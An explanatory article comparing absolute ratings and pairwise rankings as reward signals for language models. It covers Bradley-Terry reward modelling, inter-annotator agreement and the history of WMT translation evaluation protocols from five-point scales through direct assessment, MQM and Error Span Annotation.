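# Absolute ratings and relative rankings as reward signals for language models

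## What are ratings and rankings, and how does either become a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgments of what they write. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. It then answers requests, judges evaluate some of the answers, and further training makes answers like the ones they approved more likely. The judges were originally people, but today they are often other language models.

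An absolute rating is a judge's score for one output on a fixed scale, such as 4 out of 5. A relative ranking puts two or more outputs for the same input in order, without scoring any of them. A ranking of exactly two outputs is a pairwise preference. Some researchers call ratings "cardinal" feedback and rankings "ordinal" feedback. A "protocol" is the full judging procedure, including what the judge sees, the question, the scale and how the answers are combined.

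Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data, and reports that developers commonly train on rankings. It is less clear that they should. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody had compared the two on properly matched data, because each public dataset contained only one kind of judgment.

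### One sentence, two translations

Machine translation supplies a compact example. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked university students who knew German and English to judge machine translations of TED talks. In one talk the speaker describes her work "als PatientInnenanwältin – oder, wie ich manchmal sage, als ungeduldige Anwältin". She is an advocate for patients or, as she sometimes puts it, an impatient advocate. Two systems translated the phrase:

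- Translation A: "a patient woman – or, as i sometimes say, as an impatient lawyer"
- Translation B: "the patient's lawyer or, as i say sometimes, as an impatient lawyer"

Translation A confuses patients with patience. Translation B roughly keeps the meaning. Neither is good English.

In the rating task, 16 students saw one translation at a time and scored it from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In the preference task, 14 students saw two translations together and picked one, or ticked "no preference". Suppose one student gives translation A a 2 and translation B a 3, and another student prefers B.

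The reward signal is the number or comparison that training is meant to improve. The model being trained, here the translation system, is called the policy. The students' judgments could in principle serve directly as the reward, but there are far too few of them. Kreutzer and colleagues had judgments of 800 distinct translations, while their translation system had learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs.

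A second model, called the reward model, therefore learns from the judgments to predict how good a new output is. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual design, which adds a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for an input and an output together. During training, the policy writes a translation, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring translations more likely. No person looks at most of these translations, so any mistake the reward model makes directly affects the policy's training.

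A developer can also prompt a general-purpose language model to do the judging, which makes it an LLM judge. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for comparing two answers, in which the model is told to be impartial, explain its judgment briefly and finish with a verdict for one answer or a tie. A developer could instead prompt the model for a score. Developers use the judgments as data for a reward model, or in place of one.

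### From ratings to a reward

The route from ratings is ordinary regression. The reward model predicts a score for each output, and training shrinks the mean squared error between the predictions and the judges' scores:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \hat r_i\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of rated outputs, $r_i$ is the judges' score for output $i$ and $\hat r_i$ is the reward model's prediction. If the scores are 2 for A and 3 for B, a model that predicts 3 for both has errors of 1 and 0, giving a loss of 0.5. The loss is zero only if the model predicts 2 and 3. Predicting 12 and 13 would put the translations in the right order with the right gap, but the loss would be 100.

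### From preferences to a reward

A preference supplies no score to predict, so this route needs an assumption about how hidden scores produce visible choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assigns every output a hidden score $r$ and gives the probability that a judge prefers B to A as

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

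The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the judge picks B half the time. If B scores 1.0 higher, the judge picks B 73% of the time. A gap of 2.0 gives 88%, and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%.

To train the reward model, one takes each pair in the data, calls the preferred output $y_c$ (chosen) and the other $y_r$ (rejected), and minimizes the average of

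$$L_{\text{preference}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big)$$

If the student preferred B to A, the loss on that pair is 0.31 when the reward model scores B higher by 1.0, and 1.31 when it scores A higher by 1.0. The procedure is logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes it.

Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the probability is still 73% and the loss is still 0.31. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ from one input to the next. One could add 10 to the score of every translation of the German sentence above and subtract 50 from the score of every translation of another sentence, and the scores would fit the preference data equally well. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores for the same input,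 not whether an output that scores 4 on one input is better than an output that scores 3 on another. A trained network may well give roughly comparable scores across inputs, since it has learned general features of good and bad text, but the loss does not require this.

Regression on ratings also penalizes the reward model equally for scoring a response too high or too low by the same amount, whereas the loss on a single preference keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows. If a judge prefers B to A, widening the gap between their scores from 1.0 to 3.0 lowers the loss on that pair from 0.31 to 0.05. Disagreement in the data limits the gap. If 100 judges see the pair and 73 prefer B, the average loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1.0.

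*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind this approach. The first is that preferences are transitive, so a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second is that a single number captures quality. The third is that only the difference between two scores affects the choice. The fourth is that judgments are independent across pairs and do not depend on the annotator. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

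### What each route discards

A bare preference for B over A doesn't show how much better B is. Collecting many judgments of the pair helps only in part, because the share of judges who prefer B measures how reliably people notice a difference, not how much the difference matters. If every judge spots a missing full stop but half of them overlook a mistranslation, the missing full stop will produce a larger gap in Bradley-Terry scores.

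A preference also doesn't record how good either answer is. The student's preference for B doesn't show that B is good, and in this case it isn't. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Ties have the same problem. Kreutzer and colleagues observe that a rater who sees no difference between two translations cannot indicate whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

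Some protocols record more than which output won. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark a preference as slight, ordinary or strong, and offered the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. The dataset stores these answers as numbers from −3 to 3, with a special code for invalid pairs. The numbers are still relative judgments, because each one compares two outputs rather than rating a single output. According to Lambert, most developers then discard the strength and keep only the winner.

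In principle, ratings preserve both how good each response is and how much better one is than another. Their weakness is coarse resolution. A student rating two translations on a five-point scale may give both a 3 and still think one is better. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each of two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and also compare them. When the helpfulness scores were equal, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. A finer scale would presumably capture more of these preferences.

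The other weakness is that a rating carries the rater's personal severity. Take two raters who score our translations out of 100:

| | Translation A | Translation B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 70 | 80 |
| Harsh rater | 40 | 50 |

A lenient rater and a harsh rater may agree that translation B is better than translation A, and by how many points. But if each translation goes to only one rater, as often happens when ratings are expensive, the lenient rater might give A a 70 and the harsh rater might give B a 50. A reward model that fits this data well will score A higher, even though both raters consider it worse. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both outputs, so the rater's severity cancels out.

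The usual remedy is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting that rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The lenient rater has an average of 75 and a standard deviation of 5, so 80 becomes +1 and 70 becomes −1. The harsh rater has an average of 45 and the same standard deviation, so 50 becomes +1 and 40 becomes −1, and the two raters now agree. Kreutzer and colleagues standardized their ratings this way, averaged them across raters and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 before training a reward model. According to Machine Translate's reference page *Human evaluation metrics*, standardized scores have been among the main results of the yearly WMT translation evaluations since 2017.

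Standardization needs a good number of ratings from each person. With only two scores per rater, any two unequal scores become +1 and −1, whether they were 80 and 70 or 95 and 5. The method also assumes that the raters saw translations of similar quality on average. If a rater gave low scores because their batch was worse, standardizing erases a real difference. Kreutzer and colleagues note that preferences have no equivalent correction for differences between raters. A comparison removes the effect of a rater's severity, but a rater who cares mostly about grammar will still choose differently from one who cares mostly about meaning.

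### How much a number means

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguished several types of scale by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale only the order counts, so the numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the same order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero point is a convention.

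A 5-point rating is strictly ordinal, since nobody has shown that the step from "very bad" to "bad" equals the step from "good" to "very good". Averaging such ratings, or fitting them by squared error, treats them as interval data, as if the steps were equal. Stevens acknowledged that means of ordinal data are in error to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he saw little to gain from outlawing the practice because it often gives useful results.

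Bradley-Terry scores are derived from purely ordinal judgments but look like an interval scale. The zero is arbitrary for each input, and a given difference between two scores corresponds to a definite probability that one response is preferred to the other. The sizes of these differences come from the assumed formula and the pattern of agreement and disagreement among judges, so they are wrong if the formula is wrong.

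### Measuring agreement

Researchers check judgments by collecting some of them twice, from the same judge or from different judges, and counting how often they match. The raw percentage is misleading, because some matches happen by luck. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. One of them labels 30% as statements and the other 40%, so chance alone would produce agreement on $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ of the items. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators actually fill:

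$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what luck would give. Weighted versions penalize large disagreements more than small ones.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing judgments, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. With squared distance, a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. Researchers commonly treat values below about 0.67 as too low to rely on.

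Mean absolute error is a simpler measure, the average distance between two scores for the same item, in points on the scale. It therefore applies to ratings but not to bare preferences. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) had online workers score the fluency of translations on a 100-point scale. Scores for the same item differed by 14.0 points on average when one judge scored it twice, and by 28.9 points when two judges scored it. Unlike kappa and alpha, mean absolute error does not correct for chance, so two raters who score everything near 70 will have a small error even though they may not agree on which items are better.

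Kreutzer and colleagues found that standardization raised alpha between raters from 0.23 to 0.28, still far below the conventional threshold. Graham and colleagues found more mixed results. Among judges who passed a quality check, kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.48 when the researchers sorted scores into two categories, and from 0.13 to 0.17 with five. Among all judges, with four categories, it fell from 0.17 to 0.14. The researchers also drew the category boundaries differently for standardized scores, so the change may not all come from removing severity.

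Even high agreement would not show that the annotators are right. As Artstein and Poesio remark, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples: annotators may favor a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one even when it is mistaken. If all the annotators share these biases, kappa will be high despite the errors.

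### Why machine translation is a good test case

Most companies that train language models on human judgments publish little about how they collect them, but machine translation researchers have done much of this work publicly. Since 2006, the yearly workshop (later conference) known as WMT has had many systems translate the same texts and published human judgments of the translations. Its organizers have changed the judging protocol several times, including a move from ranking translations to scoring them out of 100, and others have been able to reanalyze the data and argue about the changes.

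Machine translation also has automatic metrics, which score a translation without a human judge. BLEU, the best known of the older metrics, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference translation. In a separate paper, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues note that developers use such metrics to tune translation systems, even though the metrics fall short of human assessment. A metric used this way is a reward signal, and researchers can study what happens when a system optimizes it.

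Metrics also make controlled experiments possible. Kreutzer and colleagues used sentence-level BLEU scores as simulated ratings, then converted the same scores into simulated preferences, with the probability of preferring one translation depending on the difference in BLEU. This let them train reward models on both kinds of feedback without human inconsistency, and compare the results with those from real raters. Translation is easier than open-ended conversation in one respect, because the source text limits what counts as a good output. If a protocol struggles with translation, that is some reason to doubt it for other tasks.

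## Why did translation evaluators go from ranking to 100-point scores?

WMT's organizers began with absolute ratings of translations in 2006, had switched to relative rankings by 2008, and returned to absolute ratings in 2017. Both changes fixed real faults, but a later revision of the 2017 ratings brought one of them back.

### Five-point scales

At the first two WMT evaluations, annotators gave every translation two scores from 1 to 5, one for fluency (how well it read in the target language) and one for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept). According to *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2016), a retrospective by the organizers, the scores were inconsistent and hard to normalize. Annotators also disliked the task and complained about long sentences of scrambled machine output.

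When the organizers plotted each annotator's scores, the distributions had different shapes and were often skewed in different directions. Converting the scores to z-scores doesn't remove these differences. For example, the distribution for an annotator who gives mostly 4s and a few 1s will still differ from that for one who gives mostly 2s and a few 5s.

Even in 2006, the organizers in effect used the scores as rankings, not absolute ratings. They normalized the scores of five competing translations within each sentence, according to *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012). In 2007 they also had annotators rank translations directly, found the rankings more reliable, and dropped the scales.

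Some of that advantage may be an artifact of the number of options. Two annotators choosing among five scores have more ways to disagree than two choosing among better, worse and equal, and kappa doesn't fully correct for this. In Graham and colleagues' 2013 fluency data, kappa between judges was much lower when the researchers sorted the same scores into five categories instead of two.

### Ranking five translations at once

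In the new task, an annotator saw a source sentence, a human reference translation and the outputs of five systems, and ranked the outputs from best to worst, with ties allowed. *Models of Translation Competitions* (Hopkins and May, 2013) gives an invented example for the French sentence "Il ne va pas". The judge puts "He does not go" first, "He goes not" and "He did not go" joint second, "He go not" fourth and "He not go" last. The organizers would convert this ranking into ten pairwise comparisons, nine with a winner and one tie.

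Ranking took little annotator time per comparison because five labels yielded ten comparisons. In 2012, 336 hours of usable work produced 61,695 labels, or about 20 seconds per label. But the ten comparisons are not independent, since an annotator who misreads one translation can get four of them wrong.

WMT counted two judgments of the same pair as agreeing if both put the same system ahead or both were ties. The 2012 report and its predecessor, Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2010), in *Findings of the 2010 Joint Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, give these kappas:

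| Year | Two different judges | Same judge twice |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.323 | 0.561 |
| 2010 | 0.439 | 0.601 |
| 2011 | 0.375 | 0.564 |
| 2012 | 0.284 | 0.455 |

The 2010 figures leave out comparisons with the human reference, which inflate agreement because nearly everyone ranks the reference first. The years are not strictly comparable. Through 2010 the organizers assumed that judges would agree by chance a third of the time, while the 2012 report estimates chance agreement from the data, which gives lower kappas. In 2012 the organizers also used paid online workers as judges. Still, every figure is below the conventional threshold of 0.67, including those for judges compared with themselves.

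Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) found in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* that agreement between judges in the 2010 data was reasonably high only for sentences of up to ten words, while the median sentence had twenty. When two systems produced the same Czech sentence, one annotator ranked the first copy second and the other fifth, and on another occasion ranked them fifth and fourth.

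Comparing only two systems was also inconclusive. Six people, including the main developers of both systems, made blind comparisons of two English–Czech systems on 63 sentences. One system won 125 judgments and the other won 118. All six people agreed on only 24% of the sentences, and each developer slightly preferred their own system's output. Changing the protocol has not solved this problem. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) still lists the struggle with agreement between annotators among its lessons.

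### From comparisons to a winner

WMT needed an order of systems, not a pile of comparisons. For several years it scored each system by the share of its comparisons that it won or tied:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

Counting ties this way favors systems that resemble other systems. Hopkins and May illustrate the problem with two equally good systems, A and B. Each wins a third of their comparisons and they tie in the remaining third, so both score 2/3. If someone enters an exact copy of B as a third system, B always ties with its copy, so its score rises to 5/6 even though its translations haven't changed. A's score stays at 2/3.

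This was a practical concern because many WMT entrants used the same underlying software. In the 2010 English–Czech evaluation, the system CU-Bojar won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons, and the commercial system PC-Trans 62.1%. Counting only outright wins reversed the order, with 45.0% for CU-Bojar and 49.4% for PC-Trans, because CU-Bojar had many more ties. Bojar and colleagues recommended ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. Applied to the published percentages, this formula gives both systems about 57%, so the apparent winner had depended on how ties were counted. WMT adopted the new formula in 2012.

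A second fault remained, because a system's win rate also depends on its opponents. Suppose that judges have compared three systems this many times:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | A wins 60, B wins 40 |
| A and C | 20 | A wins 18, C wins 2 |
| B and C | 300 | B wins 240, C wins 60 |

A has won 78 of its 120 comparisons (65%), and B has won 280 of its 400 (70%), so B ranks first. But A wins most of its comparisons with B, and it also beats C more often than B does. B ranks first because three quarters of its comparisons were against C, the weakest system, compared with a sixth of A's.

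Callison-Burch and colleagues describe how this could happen. In some years participants could not rank their own systems. If the makers of an excellent system did a lot of judging, their competitors' scores gradually rose, because those judgments compared the competitors with weaker systems than usual. Judges noticed this when WMT displayed the rankings live.

The human reference was another unusually strong opponent. WMT had mixed references in with the five outputs to catch careless annotators, and in 2010 the reference did at least as well as its opponent in about 96% of comparisons. A system compared with it more often would therefore lose more often. The data only partly supported this, since the correlation between how often a system was compared with the reference and the system's score was −0.43 for English–German but only −0.11 across all language pairs. The organizers left the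 references out of the scoring in 2012.

One fix, called expected wins, is to calculate the win rate against each opponent separately and then average the rates. In the example, A's win rates of 60% and 90% average to 75%. B gets 60% and C gets 15%, so A is first again.

Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, proposed a different fix, which treats each pair of systems as a match decided by the majority of judgments and then finds the order that overrules the fewest judgments. No order fits every match when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and Lopez found such cycles in 16 of 25 evaluations from 2010 and 2011. The margins of the overruled matches added up to 1,140 under WMT's original formula, 979 under the formula without ties, and 396 under the new method. This comparison favors the new method, which chooses its order by minimizing that total.

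The choice of scoring method could change which system came first. For English–German in 2012, the win rate without ties and expected wins both ranked ONLINE-B first. Lopez's method ranked RBMT-4 first because it had won 45% of its direct comparisons with ONLINE-B and lost 42%, with the rest tied. That difference was not statistically significant, and RBMT-4 had done worse than ONLINE-B against the full set of systems.

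### Which order should anyone believe?

Hopkins and May complained that the 2012 report printed five different English–German rankings with no guidance on which to trust. Nobody knows the true order of real systems, so *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* (Koehn, 2012) simulated 15 systems whose order was known. Each system had a true average quality, and the quality of its individual translations varied randomly around that average. The simulation drew five systems at a time and ranked their translations, as at WMT.

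With 10,000 simulated comparisons, the win rate without ties put 13.2% of system pairs in the wrong order, expected wins 13.1%, and Lopez's method 17.6%. With 50,000 comparisons, the first two methods each put 6.4% in the wrong order. Their similar error rates suggest that a system's luck with opponents matters little when the organizers pair systems at random and collect thousands of comparisons. The simulation did not include lopsided pairings like those in the example above, so it did not test whether luck matters more there.

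Koehn also proposed a way to avoid overstating the differences between systems. The judgments are randomly sampled with replacement 1,000 times, and the systems are ranked each time. After each system's 25 best and 25 worst ranks are discarded, the remaining range shows where it plausibly belongs. Systems whose ranges overlap go into one cluster and count as tied. For English–Czech in 2012, about 22,000 comparisons separated 13 systems into six clusters. For French–English, with about 13,000 comparisons, 14 of the 15 systems could not be separated. WMT has published clusters since 2013.

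Hopkins and May proposed testing methods by fitting a model to some of the judgments and measuring how well it predicts judgments it has not seen. Their model, a relative of Bradley-Terry, gives every system an ability and every translation a quality that varies around that ability. A judge comparing two translations perceives each one's quality with some error and declares a tie if they seem close enough. Because the model estimates all the abilities together, it can account for the strength of each system's opponents.

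In 2014 the organizers followed this advice and compared three models by their accuracy on held-out judgments. The most accurate was an adaptation of TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers had developed to rate players of online games. TrueSkill estimates each system's ability and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. After each comparison it raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's. The estimates change a lot after an upset and very little after an expected result, and they change more when they are uncertain. B's hundreds of wins over C in the example would therefore barely raise B's estimate once C was known to be weak.

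WMT used TrueSkill for its official ranking through 2016. By then, better formulas had fixed most of the problems with ties and opponents. But the annotators had never recorded how good any translation was, and no formula could recover that.

### One translation, 100 points

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, wanted to know whether WMT's best system of 2012 was better than its best system of 2007. Judges could not rank the two systems' translations against each other because each system had translated a different year's texts.

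They returned to fluency and adequacy, but used the 100-point scale that the same group had tried in 2013. Online workers saw one translation at a time and moved an unnumbered slider to show how far they agreed with a statement. The fluency statement was that the text is fluent English, and the adequacy statement was that the translation expresses the meaning of a reference translation shown beside it. They deliberately avoided labels such as "good" or "bad" because small changes in their wording can shift the scores.

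Workers did not see the source sentence, so they only had to know one language, but any mistake in the reference carried over into the score. Bojar and colleagues had already found a case where the company FCC "awarded a tunnel" in the English source but received the award in the Czech reference. Of six annotators who saw both the source and the reference, three called both machine translations fine and three called both wrong. Workers without the source could not have noticed the discrepancy.

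Each batch of 100 translations contained 30 items for quality control:

- 10 damaged copies of system outputs elsewhere in the batch. For fluency the researchers moved two words to random places, and for adequacy they deleted a run of words, such as four words from a sentence of nine to fifteen.
- 10 exact repeats of earlier items, with at least 40 other translations in between.
- 10 human reference translations.

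Workers were excluded if they did not score the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals. This removed 42% of the workers rating fluency and 48% of those rating adequacy. About 99% of the remaining workers showed no significant difference between their average first and repeat scores.

That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two averages can match even when the individual scores behind them differ widely, as judges' repeat scores did in the 2013 experiment. The method requires such errors to cancel out over many translations from one system. The researchers also standardized each worker's scores.

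To compare 2007 with 2012, Graham and colleagues had to allow for a change in the difficulty of the texts. They had one current system translate both sets. Its average adequacy was 65.0 on the 2007 texts and 56.7 on the 2012 texts, so they took the newer texts to be 8.3 points harder. The best systems of the two years had scored 54.0 and 56.0. The estimated improvement is therefore

$$(56.0 - 54.0) + (65.0 - 56.7) = 10.3 \text{ points}$$

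The same calculation for fluency gave 10.4. Czech–English had improved by more than 20 points on both measures, while English–German had gained 2.9 points in adequacy and nothing in fluency.

These are averages over seven language pairs, and the arithmetic treats the scale as an interval scale in Stevens's sense. It assumes that harder texts lower every system's score by the same number of points, whether that score is high or low. The estimate would be off if difficult sentences hurt the older, weaker systems more. Still, rankings from the two years could not have provided any estimate.

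### The 2016 trial

In 2016, WMT kept ranking as its official protocol and tested Graham's method alongside it under the name direct assessment (DA). According to *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), 150 annotators spent 939 hours on the ranking.

Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, compared the results for seven language pairs. The correlation between the system scores from the two protocols ranged from 0.920 for Romanian–English to 0.997 for Czech–English. The estimated effort was quite different:

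| | Ranking | Direct assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Work per system | 100 screens | About 500 translations |
| Time per system | About 8 hours | About 2.5 hours |

In the slides, Graham presented the DA figure as what the organizers "might need", so it is a forecast rather than a measured saving. Graham also called the comparison of judgment counts unfair because ranking had a shortcut that DA lacked in 2016. When several systems produced the same sentence, annotators ranked it once and the organizers credited the result to all of them.

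Saving researchers' time was perhaps more important. Research teams had done most of the ranking themselves, whereas online workers could do all the DA for translation into English. For translation out of English, the organizers found enough workers only for Russian.

WMT made DA its main protocol in 2017, largely because of those correlations. They are good evidence that the switch would not change the order of systems very much. They can't show that DA was more accurate, because they compare DA with the ranking method it was going to replace. They also concern averages over many translations, and two protocols can agree closely about systems while disagreeing about individual sentences. Agreement on individual sentences matters more for a reward model, because it learns from individual outputs.

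### The other systems come back

Rating one translation at a time was supposed to make a system's score independent of the other systems in the evaluation. Knowles (2021) showed in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* that it did so only under certain conditions, which WMT later stopped meeting.

The weak point is standardization, which works only if annotators see translations of similar average quality. Knowles gives an example in which an annotator scores four translations and one of them gets a 50:

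| The other three scores | Average of all four | z-score of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 75 | 37.5 | +0.39 |
| 25, 75, 100 | 62.5 | −0.39 |

If the average is low because the other translations really were worse, the 50 gets a bonus for being in bad company.

At first this did little harm, because almost every batch contained translations from every system. Then in 2019 WMT began to show annotators whole documents, so they could judge each sentence in context. They still scored sentence by sentence, but each batch now consisted of complete documents, each translated by a single system. With ten or more systems and documents often longer than ten sentences, a batch of 100 sentences could not include every system. Some pairs of systems now appeared in the same batch less than half the time.

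Knowles recalculated 46 of WMT's rankings from 2018 to 2020 as if annotators had never scored the human translations. If z-scores corrected only for how harshly each annotator scored, the order of the machine systems should not have changed.

| What changed | Isolated sentences (21 rankings) | Whole documents (25 rankings) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the systems | 4 | 18 |
| Clusters | 1 | 12 |

Removing the best or the worst system instead gave similar results. Many of the changes were small, such as two neighbors swapping places or one cluster splitting in two, but some were larger. In the 2020 English–German evaluation, the systems AFRL and PROMT_NMT were in the same cluster. When Knowles divided the raw scores of the human translations by 1.5 and left the judges' raw scores for every machine translation unchanged, AFRL became significantly better than PROMT_NMT. Dividing by 2 made PROMT_NMT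 significantly better than AFRL. Knowles chose this case because it was extreme, and it included several human translations, while most evaluations had one.

Evaluators also scored different systems on different documents, and some documents were hard for nearly every system. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian evaluation, a system that happened to be scored on harder documents could look worse than an equally good one.

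Knowles suggests having every annotator score a common set of translations first, and using only those scores to measure how harsh each annotator is. Another option is to put all systems' versions of a document in the same batch. Every system would then be judged on the same texts and alongside the same other systems, but annotators would have to read ten or more translations of the same document, which may barely differ.

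## Does marking errors or showing translations side by side improve the scores?

WMT's 2020 English–German evaluation raised a more basic objection to direct assessment than unstable z-scores. Annotators gave one of three human translations a lower score than every machine system that Google researchers later re-examined. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) suspected that the annotators were missing something, rather than that the machines had overtaken the translator. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, they asked professional translators to mark each error and computed the scores from the marks.

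### Counting errors

Their method was a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two European Union research projects. The annotator reads a translation in the context of its whole document and highlights each error. Every highlighted span gets a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a personal opinion. A fixed table of weights then turns the marks into a score:

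| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Text too garbled to mark individual errors ("non-translation") | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, and each error adds up to 5 points, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Minor punctuation errors add little to the score because they rarely affect the meaning and software can easily fix them. A missing comma that changes the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma", is a major error and adds 5 points.

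Here is how an annotator might score the two translations of the "impatient advocate" sentence:

| Marked text | Category and severity | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a patient woman" | Accuracy, major | 5 | – |
| "i" for "I" | Fluency, minor | 1 | 1 |
| "say sometimes" | Fluency, minor | – | 1 |
| Stray "as" before "an impatient lawyer" | Fluency, minor | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 3 |

Translation B wins, as it should. But a stricter annotator might count "lawyer" as a major error, because the speaker is an advocate. The word occurs once in A and twice in B, so A's total becomes 12 and B's becomes 13. B then loses because it repeats a mistake that A had less opportunity to make.

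The weights are also less principled than they look. Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. Nobody showed that a major error is five times as bad as a minor one. In Stevens's terms, MQM scores look like an interval scale, but there is little to support treating them as one.

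### What the experts changed

The study covered 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments from WMT 2020. Each segment had ten translations, including three by humans for English–German and two for Chinese–English. Six professional translators per language pair did the MQM marking, with three annotating each segment. Each annotator saw all ten versions of their assigned documents, which avoids the problem Knowles found with uneven batches.

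Freitag and colleagues also collected plain ratings from 0 to 6, once from online crowd workers and once from a separate group of professional translators. These are the resulting ranks for seven of the ten English–German translations:

| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0.75) |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 (0.91) |
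| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 (1.41) |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 (2.02) |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 (2.25) |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 (2.33) |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 (2.48) |

Under MQM, all three human translations ranked ahead of all the machines. The Chinese–English rankings changed even more. WMT's crowd workers had rated one of the two human translations, and it came last of nine. Under MQM, the two human translations took the top two places, with scores of 3.43 and 3.62 against 5.03 for the best machine (lower is better). The system DiDi_NLP fell from second of nine to ninth of ten.

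Judging by the table, most of the correction came from replacing the crowd with professionals, not from marking errors. Professionals who gave a plain 0–6 rating also ranked every human translation above the machine translations. Their English–German order differed from the MQM order only by one swap between neighbors, and their Chinese–English order matched it except for a tie. The crowd used the same 0–6 scale and produced a quite different order.

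Freitag and colleagues found that crowd ratings correlated poorly with MQM, and that some automatic metrics correlated better. The original WMT scores had other weaknesses too, since they averaged fewer than one usable rating per segment and covered different documents for different systems.

Error marking seems to help experts agree with each other, though their agreement is still not high. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that pairs of MQM raters in the Google study had an agreement of 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, and describes this as significantly better than for direct assessment or plain quality scales.

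### Marking errors, then giving a score

MQM needs trained annotators, who are scarce in many languages. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimated that an MQM judgment can cost up to about ten times as much as a direct assessment. They proposed a cheaper protocol, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which the annotator marks each error as major or minor, without choosing a category, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. Annotators use a special tag to mark anything the translation left out.

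In one example, a gardening sentence about collards, kale and chard was translated into German as cabbages, kale and lard, and the annotator gave it 17. In another, the system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" using the German verb for entering data. German needs a different auxiliary verb for entering a place, so the annotator had to mark two words for one mistake, and gave the sentence 70.

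A formula would count the burrata mistake twice, as with "lawyer" in translation B. It would also penalize length. If a segment with two major errors loses 10 points, the same text printed twice loses 20, although the translation is no worse. In ESA, the annotator therefore chooses the final score, with the errors they have just marked still visible.

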